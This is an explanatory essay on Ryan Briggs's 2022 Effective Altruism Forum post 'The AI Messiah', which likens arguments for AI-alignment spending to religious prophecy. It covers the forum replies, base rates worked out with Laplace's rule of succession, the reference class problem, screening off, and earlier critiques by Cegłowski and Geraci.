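# Ryan Briggs's "The AI Messiah" and the comparison of AI-risk belief with religious prophecy

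## What Briggs wrote and how he later qualified it

Ryan Briggs's *The AI Messiah*, a short essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 5 May 2022, compares the usual argument for spending heavily on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence with a warning that God is coming to earth. Briggs gives warnings of that form almost no weight because all the earlier ones turned out wrong. Many commenters replied that similarity between two arguments is poor evidence of whether either is sound. The exchange raises the general question of how much the failure of similar-sounding claims should count against a new one.

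Briggs is an associate professor of political science and development studies at the University of Guelph, whose profile page, *Ryan Briggs*, lists his research areas as international development, foreign aid and African politics. He is sympathetic to effective altruism, and Western University's notice for his talk *It Must Be Very Hard to Publish Null Reports* lists it among his research interests.

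### Effective altruism and AI risk in 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on them. Many give to charities that hand out bed nets against malaria or fund other cheap health measures in poor countries. Part of the movement believes in longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority today. Longtermists pay particular attention to anything that could cut humanity's future short, and AI is one of their main concerns.

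Their worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They argue, roughly, that researchers may build AGI within decades and that it could soon far exceed human abilities. They add that nobody yet has a reliable way to make such a system pursue the aims people intend, and that a very capable system with other aims could kill or permanently disempower humanity. They conclude that work on this problem, called AI alignment, deserves money and talent now because doing it beforehand lowers the chance of such an outcome. Many who accept the argument also hope that an AGI with the right aims will help end poverty and disease.

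In May 2022 this was mostly an argument about machines that did not exist. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November. The EA movement was flourishing, and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive was a leading sponsor of EA, would collapse later that year. In April 2023, on the *In Pursuit of Development* podcast episode *Making every dollar count*, Briggs recalled that people had been uneasy even while things were going well, because there was "so much more money and attention on this small group of nerds".

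### The post

Briggs begins by saying that he intends to be direct, that he means no mockery of religious people or of people who worry about AI, and that he wants to open a discussion about what EA and religion have in common. He then tells a parable in which a man walks up to you and says that God is coming to earth. The man does not know when. It will be perhaps in 100 or 200 years, perhaps later, "but maybe in 20". If humanity is not ready, everyone will die, or there could be hell on earth. If humanity has prepared well, there will be heaven on earth, and our descendants might spread across the galaxy in a civilization that lasts until the end of time.

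Briggs leaves the reader to match the parts of the parable to AI. The god is AGI, and the preparation is alignment research. Death for everyone is human extinction, and hell on earth is the less common fear that AI could cause suffering on a huge scale. Some details belong more to the AI side of the comparison than to the religious one. AI forecasters spread the arrival over a range of dates, and the galaxy comes from longtermist writing about how large the future could be. Briggs therefore creates some of the likeness himself by putting the AI argument into religious words. Without those details, the parable still contains the core of what he calls messianic, the belief that a being of vastly greater power is coming, perhaps soon, and that what people do before it comes decides whether they get paradise or ruin.

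Briggs's main claim is that the man's argument has the same form as "most arguments for large investments in AI alignment research". This allows that some arguments have a different form, and it concerns only the case for large spending, so a person could agree with Briggs and still think AGI possible or even likely. He admits that the parable may seem glib and asks readers to tell him if he is wrong.

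The sceptical part of the post is only a few sentences long. Briggs says he puts "very close to zero weight on arguments of this form", mostly because of "simple base rate reasoning". The base rate here is how often claims of this form have turned out true in the past. Briggs writes that humanity has heard many such claims and that all of them have been wrong so far, but he gives no examples or count. The obvious support for his premise is the record of millenarian movements, groups that expect an imminent and total transformation of the world, and he relies on readers to know that record in outline.

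Giving an argument no weight means leaving one's opinion where it was before hearing the argument, which is milder than deciding that its conclusion is false. But Briggs's reason also supports the harsher response, because if every past claim of some kind has been false, the natural guess is that the next one is false too. Briggs does not distinguish the two responses in the post, and his later remarks are closer to the harsher one.

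A newcomer who cannot assess the technical case for AI risk may defer to people they trust. Briggs declines to defer to experts or "elites" in the community making the claim, or in communities close to it, because doing so seems "pretty circular" to him. He does not explain the circularity, but he presumably means that people who doubt the danger seldom join a community devoted to it, so agreement among its members partly reflects who joined. He adds that deferring to such people about past claims of this form would have led one astray. Briggs does not say whether the neighbouring communities include machine-learning researchers with no tie to EA, so it is unclear how much expert opinion he would set aside.

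Briggs then concedes that some people start from a different reference class, meaning the set of past cases from which one takes a base rate, and that others have "inside view arguments they find compelling". The inside view judges a claim by its own details and evidence, while the outside view, which he favours here, judges it by the record of similar claims. He writes that he wants to point out a similarity of form, not to argue about the content of the AI arguments. He believes EA has hardly discussed this similarity, although writers elsewhere had drawn the comparison before him.

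Briggs ends the post by comparing the EA community to a religious one. He observes that many members pledge their devotion and tithe, a religious term for giving away a tenth of one's income. Many also keep special diets. Members go to mass gatherings to discuss the community's ethical concerns, and they have "clear elites who produce key texts", which they discuss in small groups. He suggests it may be no surprise that "a segment of us wants to prepare for a messiah", since religious communities quite often produce such ideas.

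He has some reason to include himself in that "us". On the podcast he said he had been a vegetarian for a decade and gave an increasing share of his income to charity. He came to these ideas in early high school through the philosopher Peter Singer, who compares ignoring the distant poor to walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Briggs said the example "crashed through my worldview" and that he had never fully recovered from it.

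The post therefore makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the case for large alignment spending has a messianic form, and that claims of that form have a bad record. The second is that EA resembles a religion in its habits, and that religions tend to produce messiahs. Either could be true without the other. An engineer outside any movement could issue a warning in messianic form, and a close-knit movement with founding texts and yearly gatherings could be right about a danger. The second claim bears only indirectly on whether the AI-risk argument is true, by suggesting another reason why people believe it. Briggs hints, but does not argue at length, that if movements like EA generate messianic ideas whatever the facts, then the popularity of such an idea within EA is weak evidence that it is correct.

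### Clarifications in the comments

One commenter asked whether Briggs's class covered only religious predictions of apocalypse or any forecast of drastic change, a category that includes some correct ones. Briggs answered that he meant any claim that "a god-like creature is coming, possibly quite soon", and that people will get heaven on earth if they do the right things before it arrives and die if they do not. He said this class was narrower than all transformative change but broader than one tied to a specific kind of technology. It felt to him like "the natural opening position" for thinking about AGI.

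This is the nearest Briggs comes to a definition, and the change from "God" to "a god-like creature" matters because the choice of category determines the base rate. A category limited strictly to predictions about God would exclude AGI. A category of predictions about powerful technologies would include nuclear weapons, and so a forecast that came true. Briggs's wording includes AGI and the failed prophecies but excludes nuclear weapons, which are not creatures. He defends the choice only by saying that it feels natural to him, which is weak support.

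In the same reply, he said he had not meant to talk anyone out of believing that AGI may pose a large risk to humanity. He found the claim's messianic character interesting in itself, and he thought people who care about AGI risk might benefit from knowing that some outsiders hear the claim that way.

When a commenter named Richard objected that there were good reasons to think AGI dangerous, Briggs, posting as ryancbriggs, agreed that people have inside-view reasons for the belief. But he found it remarkable to think that the god-like figure had failed to show up all those other times, "but that this time we're right". He expected many people to find this unsatisfactory. He also said he did not mean the parallel with religion as a criticism of EA. He wrote that religions are "kind of amazing" because they are among the few institutions that have reproduced themselves and shaped behaviour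 fairly consistently over thousands of years, and that EA could learn from them.

Briggs gave his highest praise to a comment from an opponent, Thomas, who was making a career in AI safety. Thomas described epistemic learned helplessness, in which people have met so many convincing but false arguments that they stop being persuaded by convincing arguments. Briggs said the comment expressed some of his ideas better than he had. When another reader asked what still divided the two men, he replied that trust in the inside view versus the outside view was "a very large share of it", and he placed himself nearer the humble end of the scale. His scepticism therefore rests on a second argument besides the record of prophecy, which is that people who have often been persuaded of false things have reason to distrust their own judgment of a long and clever argument, whatever its subject.

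### Form and content

Briggs says that he gives arguments of this form almost no weight, but also that he is not disputing their content. These statements are in tension, because anyone who decides in advance to give almost no weight to all arguments of a certain form has in effect judged the content of each one without reading it. The practical result is also much the same as that of a rebuttal, since a donor who adopted Briggs's attitude would give almost nothing to alignment research on the strength of such arguments.

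Briggs's near-zero weight is better read as a starting point, held before looking into the details and open to change afterwards, than as a report of only his own attitude. He does write "personally", but the record of failed claims he cites is the same for everybody, so if it justifies his attitude it should justify the same attitude in his readers. The phrase "opening position" fits the starting-point reading, as does his remark that it is "totally okay" for people with inside-view evidence to go on believing. Even so, someone who starts very close to zero needs a great deal of evidence to change their mind. Briggs does not say how much would be enough, or whether he has looked at the technical case and found it unconvincing.

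### The later restatement

Briggs later restated his view in reply to a commenter with a Chinese upbringing, who asked whether he had close friends who grew up in non-Abrahamic cultures, that is, outside the influence of Judaism, Christianity and Islam. To the commenter, Briggs seemed to assume in the post that something like religion, or even one specific form of it, is nearly universal among humans. Briggs answered that he had such friends, though not when he was young, and that he was himself "pretty steeped" in Abrahamic influences. He denied assuming that anything was universal, but said that if he were writing the post again he would put things a little differently and try harder to keep two ideas separate.

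Briggs remained "as convinced as ever" that messianic claims about AI are very likely wrong. But he now suggested that the prevalence of such claims may show only that the people making them come from cultures under strong Abrahamic influence. On this account, they use the story they know to express their hopes and fears about AI. He also did not think that one should "jump from that to complacency around AI".

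Briggs changed his position in the reply. In the original post, he treated messianic form as a reason to doubt most arguments for large alignment spending. In the reply, he treats it as a reason to doubt "specific claims", the ones that promise paradise or ruin at the hands of a god-like being. He also gives the form a cultural explanation that doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. People who grew up with Christian imagery might describe a danger in messianic terms whether it is real or imaginary. So the plainer claim, that people could lose control of very capable machines, has to be judged on other evidence.

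Briggs does not say how much of the case for alignment work remains without the messianic parts. Quite a lot may, since the argument requires only a capable system with the wrong aims and a fair chance that preparation helps, not a heaven. If those are enough to justify large spending, Briggs withdraws much of the post's criticism of that case in his reply.

His remarks on In Pursuit of Development are closer to the reply than to the post. He told the host, Dan Banik, that most of the money in EA goes to global health and that most of the people in the movement work on development causes. He did not think the rest "fringy or weird or useless". He complained that the AI side, with its utopias and dystopias, "gets overplayed because it's so interesting and fun to talk about", while distributing more bed nets does not interest people in the same way. This complaint about how much attention AI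 receives is compatible with thinking the danger is real.

On the forum, too, ryancbriggs said it was wrong to equate longtermism with EA, though he granted that longtermism had grown very dramatically. He also reported a count from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement. Of 962 roles, 161 (about one in six) were in AI, 105 were in work on pandemics and 308 were in global health and development, the field Briggs studies. He cautioned that it was hard to say how these numbers related to funding.

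## The case that the resemblance is a reason for doubt

Briggs made his argument from past failures in a few sentences and left out most of the steps. A fuller version, using his own definition of a messianic claim, goes like this:

1. Many people have claimed that a god-like being is coming, possibly soon, and that what people do beforehand will decide whether they get heaven on earth or perish.
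2. None of these claims has come true.
3. The usual case for large spending on AI alignment depends on a claim of the same kind.
4. Someone who knows only what kind of claim they are facing should expect it to come true about as often as others of that kind have.
5. So, before looking into the details, a person should think the claim about AI very unlikely to be true.

The conclusion is only a starting point, which the technical arguments could still change.

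Others had argued this way before Briggs. One was a commenter called taw, who put the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and gave such beliefs a success rate of 0%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, replied to taw in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Taken literally, 0% is too low, because no evidence could move a person who starts at exactly zero, and a run of failures, however long, does not prove that the next case will fail.

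### Putting a number on the record

A standard way to turn a run of failures into a probability is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If s out of n past claims came true, the next one has a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of coming true. The formula follows from treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing any cases, then updating on the cases. If all n claims failed, the probability is 1/(n + 2).

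Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. With 200 failures, the rule gives 1/202, or about 0.5%. This is only an illustration, since Briggs gave no count and neither he nor Thelot did this calculation. The table shows how the result depends on the number of failures. Its last two columns show how strong a person's evidence would then need to be, measured by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

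| Past failures | Chance for the next claim | Evidence needed to reach 10% | Evidence needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 1.2 times likelier | 11 times likelier |
| 50 | 1.9% | 5.7 times likelier | 51 times likelier |
| 200 | 0.5% | 22 times likelier | 201 times likelier |

For comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates in his book *The Precipice* that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. He defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

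A list of failed dates for the end of the world differs from Briggs's set of messianic claims in two ways. Many people have predicted the end without promising a god-like being or a paradise. Everyone on the list also named a date, so each prediction could be proved wrong once its date had passed. The man in Briggs's parable names no date, and someone who says that God may come in 20 years or in 200 has not yet been proved wrong. Neither has ordinary Christian belief in a second coming. It is accurate to say that none of the undated claims has come true, but too strong to say that all of them have been wrong, which is closer to what Briggs wrote.

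### Are the failures independent?

The rule of succession also treats each failure as independent evidence. One commenter on Briggs's post doubted this and asked how many independent messianic claims there are. The commenter could name Christianity and Judaism, but thought that most religions, especially small ones, were not very messianic. Thelot's description of the list supports the point, since most of the predictions on it relate to Judaism, Christianity or Islam. If a hundred preachers each work out a date from the Book of Revelation, they share a source of error, so their failures provide much less evidence than a hundred independent failures would.

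With ten independent failures instead of 200, the rule gives 1/12, or about 8%. Few people would give "very close to zero weight" to an 8% chance that a god-like being will arrive and either save or kill everyone. Briggs's argument therefore depends heavily on the number of independent failures, and nobody has a good count of them.

A sceptic can answer that the AI claim may belong to the same family. If people believe in a coming superintelligence because they grew up with the Christian story, then that tradition's failures bear directly on their belief, and something near 0.5% is again reasonable. This answer needs evidence that the belief itself came from the tradition, not only the language people use to express it. A forecaster who predicts the date of AGI from trends in computing hardware may be wrong, but not because of a misreading of scripture.

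### Predictions that nobody could survive to confirm

Another reason predictions of human extinction have a perfect record of failure is that nobody would be alive to record a success. Historians would find no successful predictions whether such predictions were nearly always wrong or fairly often right. Philosophers call these unobservable histories the anthropic shadow, and some argue that this biases estimates of catastrophic risk, much as studying only surviving companies would understate how often companies fail.

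Teruji Thomas (2024) argues against that claim in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. A simple reason to share his doubt is that survival seems to be evidence too. If 200 extinction warnings each had an independent 5% chance of being right, humanity would have had about a 1 in 28,500 chance of surviving them all. On this view, people can learn something from having survived, even though they could not have observed the alternative.

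The problem does not extend to predictions of heaven or hell on earth, because people would have been around to notice either one. Suppose half of all god-like arrivals would have ended in paradise and half in extinction. Someone who refuses to count survival as evidence should then treat 200 failures as roughly 100, and the rule gives about 1% instead of 0.5%. This change is small compared with the one from dependence. It becomes large only if nearly every arrival would have killed everyone. The most pessimistic people in AI alignment expect roughly that of a superintelligence, so the record of failed prophecy is weakest as evidence against their view.

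### Why a convincing argument may not be enough

A low starting point would matter little if a good argument could quickly move people off it. Epistemic learned helplessness, which came up in the comments on Briggs's post, is a reason to think a good argument should not do so. In the Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander recalls reading *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's work of pseudohistory, and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

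Alexander changed his mind after reading other cranks, who also seemed to have overwhelming evidence but whose theories contradicted one another. For instance, one traced the story of Noah's flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and would do better to believe archaeology professors.

He puts the principle in terms of probability. If false arguments on a subject sound just as convincing to you as true ones, then being convinced by one is no evidence, and your probability should not change. A little discernment does not help much. If a reader finds 90% of the true arguments convincing but also 60% of the false ones, a convincing argument should raise that reader's probability from 0.5% to only about 0.7%. Combined with the base rate, this makes Briggs's position much stronger, because the record of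 prophecy gives the newcomer a starting probability near zero, and the newcomer's poor judgment of arguments is a reason to stay there.

Alexander limits the idea to "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about" and trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. Most lay readers in 2022 could reasonably have put the case for AI risk in that category, since it drew on computer science and philosophy and they had no easy way to test it. A machine-learning researcher would have had less excuse for doing so. Alexander also thinks that something would be lost if everyone distrusted such arguments, because only people who follow strange arguments can discover that a basic and unquestioned belief is wrong, and he is glad that some people never learn the habit. He advises most people on how to treat arguments they cannot judge, but leaves open whether any particular argument is sound.

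Alexander could defer to the archaeologists, but Briggs will not defer to the people closest to the AI question, because he thinks that would be circular. Suppose 1,000 people hear the argument for AI risk, and the 50 who find it convincing go to work on the problem. A survey of people who work on AI risk will then find almost complete agreement, whether or not the argument is right. For the same reason, a survey of trainee priests is poor evidence about whether God exists.

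But every expert chose a field, and the public still listens to cancer doctors even though people who doubt that cancer exists go into other work. The difference is that outsiders can check whether the doctors' patients get better. Polling believers is circular when accepting the belief is the main qualification for being polled, but much less so when the respondents have shown their competence in some other way.

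### Cegłowski's visitors in robes

The best-known earlier version of this case is *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb and posted on his website, Idle Words. He was arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, in which Bostrom warns that a machine could improve itself until it was far beyond human control.

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who believe that a UFO will reach the earth in two years and that humanity must prepare. On the inside view, you talk to them for an hour and are utterly persuaded. On the outside view, they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in your experience suggests a cult. Cegłowski thinks you should listen to that suspicion even if you cannot find a flaw in their argument. Like Alexander, whom he cites, he knows that he is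 easy to persuade. In his twenties, he sometimes pulled over under a streetlight while driving home through the Vermont woods, because a radio show about the paranormal had convinced him that a UFO was about to take him.

Briggs relies on how often claims of a certain form have failed, whereas Cegłowski looks mainly at the people who make the claim. He describes AI risk as a form of religion in which atheists imagine building something with God's powers instead of believing in God from the start. He points to the urgency, the appeals for money and enthusiasts' admiration for outlandish ideas, and he counts four ways in which a superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal. This is some reason to distrust how the believers reached their view, but it is weaker evidence about machines.

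Cegłowski also makes arguments that do not depend on the resemblance. He argues that nobody can define intelligence well enough to say it can grow without limit, and that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a brilliant machine would be unlikely to pursue one simple goal until it destroyed the world. He doubts that intelligence brings as much power as Bostrom thinks, and gives the example that Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier. He also says that the neural networks of 2016 improved through more data and had no obvious part they could adjust to improve themselves. That last point has dated. Jon Lindsay, who is himself firmly sceptical about AGI, reports in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that developers at the AI company Anthropic already use its Claude model to help write software for new versions of Claude.

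Cegłowski opens his talk with a warning of doom that he considers legitimate. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and they calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory. He says they could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. He compares present knowledge of the mind to alchemy in the seventeenth century, and so distrusts anyone who builds long arguments on it. This is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of catastrophe, but equally a reason to doubt confident assurances of safety, because nobody can do a calculation like the physicists' for AI.

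### What the religious parallel implies

Writers who agree that AI predictions resemble religious ones draw different conclusions from the resemblance. Briggs infers that messianic claims about AI are very likely false. Robert Geraci, the scholar of religion who did the most to establish the comparison, mainly describes a cultural pattern.

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found three similarities between popular books on robotics and AI and early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. In both, writers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect human beings to take on purified bodies to live there. In the AI version, people leave their bodies and live on as software. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traced the pattern mostly to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who replace God with evolution as the guarantee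 that the new world will come.

He also compared the West with Japan. In Shinto, a traditional Japanese religion, spiritual power can be present in manufactured objects, and Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories brought in their first industrial robots. Japanese writers on robotics could give the machines a religious meaning without predicting an apocalypse. The contrast is evidence that culture, as well as technology, shapes what people expect from robots.

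Geraci thinks the predictions deserve attention because they influence public debate and research funding, "whether or not they are plausible". He does not say that they are false, and in *Religion among Robots* he leaves open whether technical progress will ever lead to AGI. His history also fits the hope of paradise much better than the fear of extinction. Moravec and Kurzweil expect progress to save humanity more or less inevitably, while people who work on alignment fear that things will go badly unless somebody intervenes.

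In a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies used Geraci's work to argue for disbelief. The student proposed that people who predict the end of the world deserve no trust unless they can show how they differ from those who wrongly predicted it before. Climate scientists pass this test, in the student's view. One review examined 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, and found that all of them correctly projected warming and ten matched the observed rate. The student thought AI researchers fail the test because they have so often promised too much. Japan, for example, spent $850 million on its Fifth Generation computing project, which ended in disappointment in 1992. The student therefore objected to Ord's ranking, which puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 10% for AI and only 0.1% for climate change.

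Readers found the comparison uneven. One who had worked on climate for almost ten years replied that the successful climate predictions were about intermediate matters such as temperature, and that AI researchers had made similar successful predictions. Neither group had yet seen a forecast of apocalypse come true. Another reader listed cases where AI had progressed faster than forecasters expected, including the defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the student conceded that these made AI risk somewhat more credible. Progress since 2022 has further weakened the complaint about broken promises. The student concluded only that the religious parallel should lower the credibility of AI warnings by some uncertain amount, and still considered AI dangerous in more ordinary ways.

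The suspicion has since spread. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) describes it as common in a rapidly growing community of AI critics, and notes the creed-like "we believe" in a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Lindsay, a scholar of international security, compares AGI talk to prophecies of the end times and puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero. But his reasons for that estimate are separate from the comparison. He thinks that computers cannot care about anything, that AGI enthusiasts misunderstand intelligence, and that companies profit from stories of both paradise and doom. The religious echoes alone would give a reader who rejected those views little reason to accept his estimate.

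Thelot relies on the resemblance much more. The essay lists six stages that most millenarian stories share: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue by some higher power, and a utopia. Thelot finds all six in talk about AI, with the researcher who solves alignment as the rescuer, and concludes that the similarities make the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties. Thelot doesn't call the warnings false, but a government that followed this advice would treat them much as if they were. The six stages are too loose to support that conclusion. Thelot's own example of a non-religious rescue is scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, and such a story would fit the pattern just as well if the asteroid were real.

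## The case that the arguments must be judged on their content

Most of Briggs's critics on the forum accepted that messianic prophecies have failed but disputed how much anyone can learn about AI from that record.

### Which past cases to count

Jackson, the commenter who asked Briggs how wide his reference class was, agreed that supernatural prophecies had a bad record but did not think technical worries about AI belonged with them. He said other hard-to-believe warnings of drastic change had sometimes come true. In 1942, a physicist could have warned that atomic weapons were coming, in 10 years or in 100, and that humanity might go extinct if it did not prepare. In January 2020, a doctor could have warned that a new disease might kill millions unless a whole province locked down that day. In 1519, an Aztec scout could have reported strangers landing from giant boats. In Jackson's example,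 the ruler ignores the scout's report because a few priests think the strangers are a returning god and priests are always wrong, and the Spanish then destroy his civilization.

Jackson chose these cases in hindsight, so they show only that such warnings sometimes come true. A fair count would include false alarms such as the swine flu of 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The atomic warning was also only half right, since the weapons were built within three years but humanity has survived.

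Briggs answered that he meant only claims about a god-like creature, which excludes bombs and viruses but perhaps not the conquest of Mexico. Another commenter thought the arrival of foreigners with overwhelming weapons fitted Briggs's description surprisingly well, but found it much harder to think of cases where good preparation had led to anything like heaven. The closest was the Perry Expedition, the American naval mission that pressed Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. Jackson added the Musket Wars in New Zealand, in which Māori tribes that acquired European guns early could overrun their neighbours. Preparation helped those tribes, but the Māori as a whole suffered terribly in as many as 3,000 battles and raids between 1807 and 1837.

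Even one success roughly doubles the probability given by Laplace's rule. With 200 failures, the probability rises from about 0.5% to about 1% (2/203). With one success and ten independent failures, it is about 15% (2/13).

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. A case belongs to many classes with different success rates. A smoker who runs marathons, for example, has one life expectancy as a smoker and another as a runner. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. He thought part of the problem disappears once people accept that a probability is always relative to some description. On this view, the AI-risk argument has one probability of being right given that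 it is a messianic claim and another given that it is a warning about technology. But Hájek conceded that people must still decide which description to use.

A traditional answer, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The narrowest class for AGI would be warnings about machines that surpass people at almost everything, and none of those has yet been shown to be right or wrong. Anyone following Reichenbach's advice therefore has to widen the class, and could do so by including either prophecies or warnings about other technologies.

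Someone who is unsure which comparison class is right can average the estimates from both, weighted by their confidence in each. Suppose a person is 90% confident in the prophecy class, which gives a 0.5% chance that the warning is true, and 10% confident in a class of technological warnings of which one in ten comes true. That person should start at about 1.5%, and most of that figure comes from the class they think is probably wrong. A small doubt about the choice of class can therefore change the estimate more than another hundred failed prophets would. One commenter called this kind of dispute "base-rate tennis" and expected people to learn much more by studying the details of each cause.

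### Why the prophecies failed

The commenter Richard pointed out that a person could dismiss climate scientists the same way, by saying that all the earlier warnings of disaster were wrong. Another commenter wrote an environmental version of the parable, in which human greed is bringing a terrible disaster, maybe in 100 or 200 years but maybe in 20. People could all die unless they change, but if they do change, they will live in harmony and solve many of their other problems. This commenter agreed that some environmentalists are very ideological but did not think this was much reason to doubt climate change.

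Briggs's definition lets him avoid the comparison with environmental warnings, because they involve no god-like creature. But he then needs to explain why warnings about such creatures should fail more often than other warnings. One possible reason is that gods don't exist. A commenter who took this view wrote that "gods are imaginary, and AI is real". If that is the whole explanation, the failed warnings about gods are not evidence about a machine that companies are trying to build.

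Another possible reason is that people readily invent stories in which a great power arrives and settles everything, and then believe them on little evidence. Computer scientists could have this weakness as much as preachers, and Briggs's reply to Richard seems to assume something like it. Both explanations are probably partly correct. If so, the record of prophecy is a reason for caution about warnings of AI risk, but a weaker one than 200 failed warnings about machines would be.

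### What the parable leaves out

One commenter added evidence to Briggs's parable. In this version, the man shows that anyone who learns the rituals for praying to the approaching god gets real benefits. Companies have already made billions of dollars from "industrialized prayer", and the prayers keep getting easier and more effective. The commenter thought you should then take very seriously the claim that a god is approaching, but that without such proof you should dismiss the man.

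This is a strong reply because the failed prophets had nothing similar to show. By 2022, AI systems could already do useful work, so the claims about them clearly had some basis. But people would also have expected AI to be useful if it were going to remain a tool, like the search engine. Its usefulness was even weaker evidence that AGI would kill everyone, since a system that does what people ask seems helpful rather than dangerous.

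Others argued that the AI story differs from the classic messiah story, in which believers know what the god wants. People would be making the AI themselves and might not understand its aims, which one commenter thought was more like a sorcerer summoning a demon. This difference is real, but stories about demons have come true no more often than stories about messiahs.

Another commenter recommended *X-Risk*, Thomas Moynihan's 2020 history of the idea of human extinction. Moynihan distinguishes a religious apocalypse, which God controls, from a catastrophe that would destroy everything of value and that only people can prevent. Briggs's parable mixes the two, because his god is coming whatever people do, but their preparations decide what happens after it arrives. AGI will arrive only if people build it, so they could also delay it or choose not to build it. The commenter was unsure how well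 people keep to Moynihan's distinction in practice. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable, and expects a good one to solve every problem, has mostly returned to the religious idea of apocalypse.

### Doubting the believers and doubting the belief

Briggs had also suggested that a community like EA might be prone to messianic ideas. One commenter agreed that this matters to anyone whose only reason for worrying about AI is that people in EA do. Similarly, a patient who has not seen the evidence relies on the doctor's reasoning, so any fault in that reasoning undermines the patient's belief too. But people can read the arguments about AI for themselves. The commenter imagined meeting the world's most optimistic man on a clear day with a pleasant breeze, and hearing him remark on the lovely weather. It would be a mistake to doubt that the weather is nice just because he would probably have said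 so anyway.

Not everyone who worried about AGI had examined the arguments for themselves. Another commenter had asked many EAs who worked on AGI risk, or were interested in it, why they thought it was so important. One of the first reasons they gave was that a lot of smart people were very worried. Briggs's doubts about the community apply fully to people who believe for that reason.

The cheerful man is an example of screening off, in which learning stronger evidence makes weaker evidence irrelevant. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains it with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the path slippery 90% of the time it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery path is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is running, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing:

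P(slippery | night, sprinkler) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

An expert's opinion is evidence for a claim because true claims tend to have good arguments behind them and experts tend to notice those arguments. Once you know the arguments yourself, the expert's opinion adds little.

Yudkowsky makes two qualifications that help Briggs. First, the listener has to understand the arguments, which are otherwise "just impressive noises". Second, authority always has some value, because an expert is more likely to know about counterevidence that nobody has mentioned. A reader named Robin added that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. So a newcomer in 2022 who could not follow the technical case for AI risk still had reason to care who was making it.

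The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on AI alignment and so had a stake in the question, had already used screening off against Cegłowski's talk about visitors in robes, in Matthew Gray's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Gray accepts that looking like a crank counts somewhat against a person's ideas. But he argues that if one apparent crank has good arguments that AGI will arrive within a century, and another has none for a UFO landing in Greenland, their appearance hardly matters once you have heard them both. He also points out that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, and that anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason, when they should have studied the engineering, lost their money.

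Much of the reply concerns Cegłowski's claims about machines. He says that Stephen Hawking could not get a cat into a carrier, and MIRI answers that an AI with an internet connection could hire somebody to do it. Cegłowski also says that complex minds have complex motives, and MIRI answers that a company can make very complicated plans in pursuit of one simple goal, profit. Readers can assess these answers without knowing anything about who gave them.

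One weakness of the comparison with aviation is that the Wright brothers could prove their claim by flying. MIRI admits that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem". It also notes that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that we have to look at their arguments and results to tell them apart. In 2017, people worried about superintelligence had many arguments but few results.

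### How far evidence can move a low starting point

Screening off does not remove Briggs's base rate. A speaker's odd appearance may stop mattering once you know the arguments, but the arguments still have to raise the probability from wherever it started. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in response to evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

new odds = old odds × (how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true)

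A 0.5% chance is odds of about 1 to 200. Evidence that is 50 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false raises those odds to about 50 to 200, which is a probability of about 20%. The same evidence would bring a person who started at even odds to about 98%. Two people can therefore agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about AI because they started with different probabilities.

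It takes strong evidence to justify a factor of 50. MIRI says that an argument is useful if it is more likely to work when its conclusion is true. It gives the example of two clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. Insults work equally well against both, but only the second clown's claim implies that 0 = 1. Few arguments about AI are that decisive, and most readers have to go by how convincing an argument seems. A reader who finds 90% of true arguments convincing would have to find fewer than 2% of false ones convincing to justify a factor of 50.

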